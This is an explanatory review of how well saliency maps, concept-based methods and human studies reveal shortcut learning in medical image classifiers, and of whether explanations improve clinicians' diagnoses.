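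If the marker also predicts the label in the test images, accuracy will not reveal that the model relies on it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) balances the markers across classes in the test images, so that relying on them lowers accuracy. Its markers for chest X-rays and skin photographs include a square in a fixed place, a square in a random place and faint noise over the whole image. The noise is useful because a heat map has no particular region to highlight.

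### What saliency maps reveal

Adebayo and colleagues planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The ideal map for a network that relies on one of these shortcuts highlights only that shortcut. The table shows how similar the real maps of tagged X-rays were to this ideal, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical.

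| Method | Hands: faulty network | Hands: sound network | Knees: faulty network | Knees: sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they resembled the ideal map even when the network ignored the tag, so an engineer who saw a bright tag could easily conclude that a sound network was faulty. On the dog photographs, the input gradient scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. SSIM may account for some of this overlap, because the ideal map is blank apart from the tag, and any mostly dark map will match the blank part.

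None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. Adebayo and colleagues judged that maps of images without a marker did not reveal the tag or the stripes either. On the hand X-rays, the faulty and sound networks' maps of untagged images did differ, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. But separately trained networks often produce different maps anyway, and an engineer with one suspect network has no sound copy to compare it with.

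A simpler demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) had a more encouraging result. A network learned to recognise cars by a small white square in the top-left corner. On images with the square, the map's peak fell on it 96 per cent of the time for a plain saliency map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the peak still fell on the empty corner 56 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively, which might prompt an engineer to investigate why that corner mattered. However, a bright square in a fixed position is about the easiest fault to find, and a hospital's images may contain nothing like it.

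Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays with planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive images. The test set had the same proportion of altered positive images, so accuracy rose with that proportion and was almost perfect at 100 per cent.

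The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the marker's pixels that are among the top 10 per cent of the map. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top tenth, the score is 0.8. A random map would average 0.1. A second measure checks whether the map changes when adding the marker to an image changes the diagnosis.

They compared Attri-Net, a classifier that first computes a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on that map, with five methods applied to a ResNet-50. Attri-Net gave the best balance across the three faults. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding combinations of regions, was the best of the five. It detected the tag very well but did poorly on the thin vertical lines, probably because a compact region can cover a tag but not a line. Guided backpropagation highlighted the marker about equally whether or not the training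 images had contained it.

That last comparison is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. Sun and colleagues scored only images whose diagnosis changed when they added the marker. They set the ideal score at 0 for a network trained without markers, but a faithful map could reasonably highlight the marker even there, because it had changed the diagnosis.

### Looking for concepts instead of pixels

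Blur has no single location on a map, but concept-based methods could still find it if it corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values. These methods need example images of the fault, so somebody has to suspect it first.

Adebayo and colleagues tested concept activation vectors (TCAV) on the same planted faults. When they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV identified the networks that relied on it. Unlike the saliency maps, it did not flag sound networks as faulty. But it did not detect reliance on the blur, even when they supplied blurred images. When they supplied only medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

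Later tests showed that concept methods produce false positives too. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual methods test for the wrong thing. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from a layer's values. If most melanoma photographs in the test collection have a black ring around them and few other photographs do, any network that recognises melanoma will have internal values that also predict the ring, even if the network never uses the ring.

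ICON divides the variation in a layer's values among all the concepts and the diagnosis. When two of them could explain the same variation, ICON credits the stronger one. As a simplified example, suppose the diagnosis alone explains 40 per cent of the variation, the ring alone explains 30 per cent, and both together explain 41 per cent. ICON credits 40 per cent to the diagnosis and 1 per cent to the ring, and reports the other 59 per cent as unexplained.

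Rane and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network (VGG-16) trained on images without rings. They audited it with image collections in which the correlation between ring and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe attributed up to 12 per cent of the total importance to the ring, and two versions of concept vectors also kept flagging it. ICON attributed less than 1 per cent to it in the last two layers. They then trained networks with the ring in up to 90 per cent of the melanoma images, and ICON's figure for the ring at the final output rose to 43 per cent. Its low figure for the first network was therefore not simply due to an inability to detect reliance on rings.

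ICON also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans was 60.0 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent by chance. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex did not predict drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. The retraining is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence of the shortcut than ICON's attribution alone. However, sex was on the list of 30 concepts that the researchers had supplied.

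Nicolson (2024) examined further weaknesses of concept vectors in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*. Vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix related concepts or depend on where the concept appears in the image, which can produce misleading explanations of a melanoma classifier. Nicolson also built concept vectors from written descriptions instead of labelled images and used them to find faults in a chest X-ray classifier. This makes it easier to check a long list of suspected faults, but a person still has to write the list.

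### Finding faults without a list

A team that does not know what to look for can search for unusual behaviour instead. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, did this for skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They computed how much each internal channel contributed to the output for every image, then grouped images with similar patterns. A person inspects the unusual groups and decides whether each reflects a fault or a rare but valid medical sign.

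They compared this with grouping the saliency maps themselves. For a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, grouping saliency maps revealed the black ring, which is always in the same place, but not the distinct group of images with a ruler beside the lesion, since rulers can lie anywhere. The internal channels revealed both. However, grouping saliency maps easily revealed artificially brightened chest X-rays, which were hard to recognise in a diagram of the internal channels.

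The researchers fitted a concept vector to some examples of a fault, then ranked all the other images by how strongly they matched it. This usually found affected images better than any single channel did, as expected if networks spread a concept over many channels. It also found images with rulers and pacemakers that human labellers had missed.

When the researchers used the vector to outline the black ring they had made, the outline overlapped little with the ring's true area because the networks had responded mainly to the ring's inner border. The outline showed what the networks used, which differed from what a person would have drawn.

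Pahde and colleagues then tried to remove the faults. One method subtracts the fault's direction from the network's internal values, but only for images that seem to contain the fault. They measured accuracy on clean images and on images from every class with the fault added.

| Images and planted fault | Clean images | Fault added to all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, black ring | 0.87 | 0.60 |
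| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 |

All the correction methods the researchers tried raised accuracy on the altered images. But the corrected skin classifier was still 27 points less accurate when the ring was present, so the correction only partly removed the fault, even though they had planted it, found it and targeted it.

### Known and unknown faults

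A method that finds a planted fault may still miss an unknown one. The researcher who planted a tag knows which images to inspect, which class to explain and which concept to supply, but an engineer auditing a new classifier does not. Planted faults also tend to be strong and visible, because a weak one might not affect the classifier. Failure to find a planted fault is more informative than success, because a method that misses a strong fault in a known place is unlikely to find a subtle one elsewhere.

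The number of maps to inspect is another obstacle. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts, points out that finding one with saliency maps requires experts to review large sets of them by hand. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reduces this work by summarising maps over a whole dataset, and it exposed a reliance on shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. However, a person must still be able to recognise the fault in the summary.

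Some signals are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites a finding that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which experts see no sign of it. If race predicts the diagnosis in the training data, a classifier could use that signal, and even a perfectly faithful heat map might show only ordinary anatomy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, found that explanations often contain substantial information about a planted fault in a form that people cannot see. A computer might be able to extract that information, but it would first have to learn from examples of faulty and sound networks.

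Pahde and colleagues' search needs no list of suspected shortcuts, but it relies on faults being unusual. If most images of a disease contain the same artefact, using it is the network's normal behaviour, and a search for outliers may miss it. They suggest also examining the network's most typical strategies for each diagnosis. ICON gives a different kind of warning by reporting how much of the variation in the network's output its list of concepts fails to explain. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the patient's true age left about 22 per cent of that variation unexplained. The unexplained part could come from a shortcut that nobody listed, or from a listed concept that the network represents in a way ICON's linear method cannot capture.

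## Experiments with people: lay observers and clinicians

In the last step of Pahde and colleagues' search for faults, a person looks at a group of unusual images and decides what they have in common. Many explanation methods rely on a step like this, and a deletion test cannot measure how well people do it. Researchers have therefore tested members of the public, who try to work out what one part of a network responds to, and doctors, who make diagnoses with and without explanations.

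### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units are easier to understand in larger networks. They had reason to expect this, since networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's, and a network with more units has less need for superposition, which makes one unit respond to several features.

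In the task, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These examples are either photographs or synthetic pictures that a program has adjusted to raise or lower the unit's activation. The participant is then shown two new images and chooses the one they think activates the unit more. If the strong examples all show striped fur and the weak ones show plain surfaces, the new image with stripes is probably correct. Random guessing would be right half the time.

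The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. People shown photographs as examples chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not make networks easier to understand either. Synthetic pictures were less useful than photographs for every network tested with both.

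Even the 80 per cent score exaggerates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to 50 per cent when they were synthetic pictures. An interpretation that works only for the most extreme images would be of little use for an ordinary X-ray.

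### An automatic version of the task

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have taken more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to match human judgments.

Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples E. A plus sign marks strongly activating images and a minus sign marks weakly activating ones. The program calculates

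D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts it into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/0.16))

Suppose the strong new image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak new image has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then D = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and p is 0.92. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs. The calculation of p here divides D by 0.16, although the paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier. With multiplication, no score could exceed 0.66, but the reported scores reach 0.99, so division is presumably correct.

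The automatic scores correlated at 0.98 with the human scores when averaged by network. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants confirmed its predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to score higher, which is expected if extra units reduce superposition. However, a layer's depth also affected its score and may explain part of this trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that widening layers may make a network more interpretable, while adding layers may not.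 Two networks with equal parameter counts could therefore differ in interpretability.

A unit can score highly without doing anything useful. One that responds to blue is easy to understand, but a network made only of such units would classify poorly. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its random units responded to colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that more complex detectors replaced simple ones for colours and shapes.

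### Correct answers without useful examples

A participant can sometimes solve the original task by elimination. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other image is probably correct, whatever the strong examples look like. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They replaced the strong examples with images that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If people needed to understand the unit to solve the task, their scores should have dropped to 50 per cent.

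| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 scored higher after Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines. The raw scores therefore cannot show which network is easier to understand.

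The reversed order is also uncertain, because the transformer's lower baseline left more room for improvement. Suppose a participant understands the unit in a fraction k of trials and otherwise answers correctly at the baseline rate b. The score is then k + (1 − k)b, so k = (score − b)/(1 − b). This makes k nearly equal for the two networks, at 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32. Each baseline also has a margin of error of about two points. These results suggest that the task does not distinguish between the two networks.

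The control experiment covered only two of the nine networks from 2023, so the conclusion that scale brought no gain relies on raw scores whose true chance baselines are mostly unknown.

The automatic version has the same weakness. If the strong examples were equally similar to both new images, the terms with E⁺ would cancel. In the worked example, D would then be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and p would still be 0.65. A close match with human scores cannot reveal this problem, because people use the same shortcut.

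### Where a feature fires and what it represents

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In both, participants see nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, heat maps showing where it fires in each, and one synthetic picture. In the first task, they click on a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence.

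The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, since a polysemantic unit has no single correct description. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a much longer list of features, almost all of which must be zero. In a base-size vision transformer, each image patch has 768 values. The autoencoder uses them to compute the strengths of 7,680 features, keeps the 38 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's list of 768 numbers and adds up the results to rebuild the original values. Since the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to specialise.

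The autoencoders' copies reproduced between 71 and 90 per cent of the variation in the original values, so some of what the networks computed lay outside the features that people saw. When the researchers retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features had a reasonably close match in the new set. This is weak repeatability for some networks, although leaving out the unmatched features changed no network's clicking score by more than 3.3 points. It is also uncertain whether autoencoders make features easier to understand. In an exploratory test with the automatic score, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

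#### Scoring the answers

To score a click, the program finds p, the fraction of pixels in the heat map that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m, the same fraction for a pixel of average heat. The score is

0.5 × p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If m is 0.7 and someone clicks on a pixel with p = 0.85, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. But random clicks would average 0.40 in this example, and less for a feature that fires in a smaller area. Someone who ignored the examples and clicked on the main object in every photograph, however, might score well above 0.5. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would measure that advantage.

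A program scores each description for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the description's similarity to the image regions that activate the feature most, measured with the image-and-text network CLIP. The chance level for plausibility is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

#### Results for six transformers

The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people on almost 6,000 features, chosen because they mattered most to each network's classification of 559 photographs.

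| Network | Clicking score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-S and ViT-B learned from photographs with class labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from very large datasets. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All four did worse than ViT-B on both tasks.

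Every network except ViT-S has the same base size, so the study mainly compares training methods and provides little evidence about parameter count. The only size comparison is between ViT-S, with about 22 million parameters, and ViT-B, with about 86 million. The larger network did better on clicking and agreement and about equally well on plausibility, but one pair cannot establish a trend.

Participants were most confident with DINOv2, but their clicking and agreement scores were lowest with it. People can therefore feel that they understand a feature without being able to say where it will fire, so asking them whether they understand it is a poor substitute for testing them.

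The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were in small areas of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score and 0.99 with plausibility. Some correlation with clicking is unsurprising, because a feature confined to one spot gives people an obvious place to click. The correlation with plausibility is more interesting, because describing a feature involves no clicking. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship in the 2023 data between how localised a unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit.

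Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because it did not correlate significantly with any of three benchmarks. With only six networks, a correlation would have had to be very strong to be significant. The correlation between the clicking score and classification accuracy was −0.48, close to the correlation for the automatic score across 835 networks, so the two studies are compatible.

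### Clarity and redundancy in SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures that also suggest an effect of model size. A program collects the images that activate a unit most, crops them to the relevant part, and uses a pretrained network such as CLIP to turn each crop into a vector. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. To measure polysemanticity, the program sorts the vectors into two groups, sums each group and subtracts the cosine similarity between the two sums from 1. If one group comes from crops of drainage tubes, the other comes from crops of rib edges, and the cosine similarity is 0.3, the unit's polysemanticity is 0.7. Redundancy is the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it.

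In experiments with more than 218 people, the measures of similarity, clarity and polysemanticity correlated above 0.74 with human judgments. The program was often better than participants at picking the odd one out of three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues point out that paid online workers have a reason to hurry. But if the program detects similarities that people miss, it could also overestimate how much people understand.

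Among networks trained on everyday photographs, ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units than larger ResNets, while ResNet-101 had more redundant units. The ResNets had clearer units than the vision transformers. In general, small and less accurate convolutional networks looked less interpretable, which seems to contradict the 2023 experiments with people.

These measurements come from the last layer before the output, which has 512 channels in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, though ResNet-50 has little more than half of ResNet-101's parameters. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 has too few units for its features. This explanation is based on width and is consistent with the higher automatic scores for wide layers.

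They also used the program on a melanoma classifier and found units that responded to rulers, plasters and reddish skin. Removing 40 of the 512 units in one layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20 per cent, so removing the labelled units did not fix the fault. Retraining the classifier on images with added artefacts worked much better.

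### Conflicting results or different questions

The methods differ in what they measure and in which parts of a network they examine.

| Method | What it measures | Parts tested | Result on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two images, 2023 | Whether people can predict which image activates a unit more | Random units from many layers | No gain from 6.8 to 89 million parameters |
| Automatic version, 2024 | Whether image similarity gives the right choice | Almost all units in 835 networks | Higher scores in wider layers, lower in more accurate networks |
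| Clicking and describing, 2026 | Whether people can locate and name a feature | Important features from the last layer | One pair of sizes, in which the larger did better |
| SemanticLens, 2025 | Whether a unit's strongest images resemble one another | Units in the last layer before the output | More polysemantic units in a narrow ResNet, more redundant ones in a large ResNet |

A unit can do well on one measure and badly on another. If its strongest images all show dogs, SemanticLens gives it a high clarity score, but a participant still may not know which of two new dog photographs activates it more. Participants can also answer correctly by elimination when a unit has low clarity. An average over many layers can hide a gain in the last one. In the 2023 study, people understood the later layers of the networks trained on 400 million images better than the early ones. This pattern was much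 weaker in the same architectures trained on less data.

The findings on training conflict more directly. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard version, but the automatic score for a ResNet-50 fell during most of its training. The choice of layer might explain this conflict too, and calculating both measures for the same units would help to settle it.

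None of these studies isolates the effect of parameter count. The best-supported pattern is that wider layers are easier to interpret, and there is some evidence that convolutional networks have clearer units than transformers. All the human tests used everyday objects, which most people can recognise, whereas recognising a feature that responds to early pneumonia would take medical training.

### A radiologist's ratings of 150 maps

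In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) asked a radiologist with five years' experience to judge saliency maps for breast, chest and knee scans, each made up of a stack of slices. The radiologist, who was not told which network had produced each map, recorded whether it highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

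One network was a three-dimensional ResNet-50 with 46 million parameters, explained with Grad-CAM. The other was a transformer with 23 million parameters, explained with its own attention weights. The table shows how many of the 50 maps of each kind passed.

| Scans | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: lesion's core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: lesion's core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
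| Chest CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Total out of 150 | 37 | 0 | 136 | 57 |

The smaller network had much better maps, but its size may not be the reason. As in Cedro and Chlebus's comparison, the networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, and here the explanation methods differed too. The ResNet classified knee scans poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the transformer. Even an accurate map of a network that has barely learned to find the injury could well highlight the wrong slice.

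Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one rater and no precise outlines of the lesions. A chance baseline would also help. If a lesion appears in 8 of the 32 slices of a breast scan, picking one slice at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, the same as the ResNet's overall success rate. The ratings measure how well the maps locate lesions, so even the transformer's maps might not show what determined its diagnosis.

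### Whether explanations improve diagnosis

A doctor may like a map without changing their diagnosis. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and matched them with similar parts of training images ("this looks like that").

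| Stage | Average error | Confidence (1 to 5) | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 3.18 | 35% |
| Model's estimate added | 15.7 days | 3.33 | 70% |
| Explanation added | 14.3 days | 3.39 | 73% |

The model's estimate helped the clinicians a lot, but the further improvement with explanations was not significant. Their confidence rose significantly at both steps. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by always accepting its estimate. Doctors normally work out fetal age by measuring the head, so they were not used to judging it by eye.

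Six participants became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change, calculated from the ten changes, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the change.

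Trust did not increase. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change within chance variation. In an earlier thesis version of the study, Nicolson concluded that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they do not match the user's own reasoning. Participants' comments make this plausible (one found the explanations "very confusing"), but the average scores do not establish it.

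Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means moving towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than one's own, and not moving towards it when it is further away. For example, if a clinician says 150 days, the model's estimate is 160 and the truth is 170, moving towards 160 is appropriate. Reliance was appropriate for 66 per cent of images without explanations and 69 per cent with them, which again was not a significant difference.

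#### A positive result in dermatology

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations significantly improved dermatologists' accuracy. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin images with only an AI's answer, and then the same images with explanations as well. The explanations named the medical signs behind the diagnosis and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent.

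The gain of 2.8 points amounts to about half an image per doctor. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, part of the gain could come from seeing the images again. Showing the explanations first to half the doctors would have separated the two effects. Still, these explanations used the signs dermatologists look for, which may be why they helped more than the sonographers' heat maps.

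#### Evidence from 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Thirty-three of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Among studies that measured each outcome directly, 24 of 33 reported that explanations raised trust or confidence, and 23 of 34 reported better diagnostic decisions.

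The second figure overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies compare doctors who had no AI with doctors who had both an AI's answer and an explanation. In one of the studies with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's answer and 88.5 per cent when SmoothGrad maps were added. The maps contributed only 0.8 of the 6 points, which was not significant, and 31 per cent of the changes doctors made because of the maps were wrong.

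Heat maps did no better in other studies that the reviewers rated as low-risk. In an emergency department, 45 doctors who saw an AI's answers and Grad-CAM maps during their normal work with chest X-rays did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone. However, a study of a deployment at three medical centres reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the setting and the design of the explanation may matter.

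Accuracy in an experiment can also differ from accuracy at work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students viewed images one at a time on their own devices, without the viewing conditions of a clinic, and their accuracy was lower than expected.

### When the AI is wrong

An explanation would be most valuable if it helped a doctor notice a wrong answer. Only six of the 51 studies tested this directly. Two found that explanations made doctors safer, two found that they made doctors less safe, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations made doctors less safe, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as compliance with deliberately wrong answers and in another as compliance in general, so it is unclear how often the clinicians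 accepted wrong answers.

In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. Researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the failure cannot be due to an inaccurate saliency method.

Both studies with positive safety results changed how doctors used the AI. One gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other gave 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Ud Din and colleagues think comparing alternatives makes doctors reason more actively than looking at a highlighted area does. But some of the sonographers became less accurate even though they also saw similar past cases.
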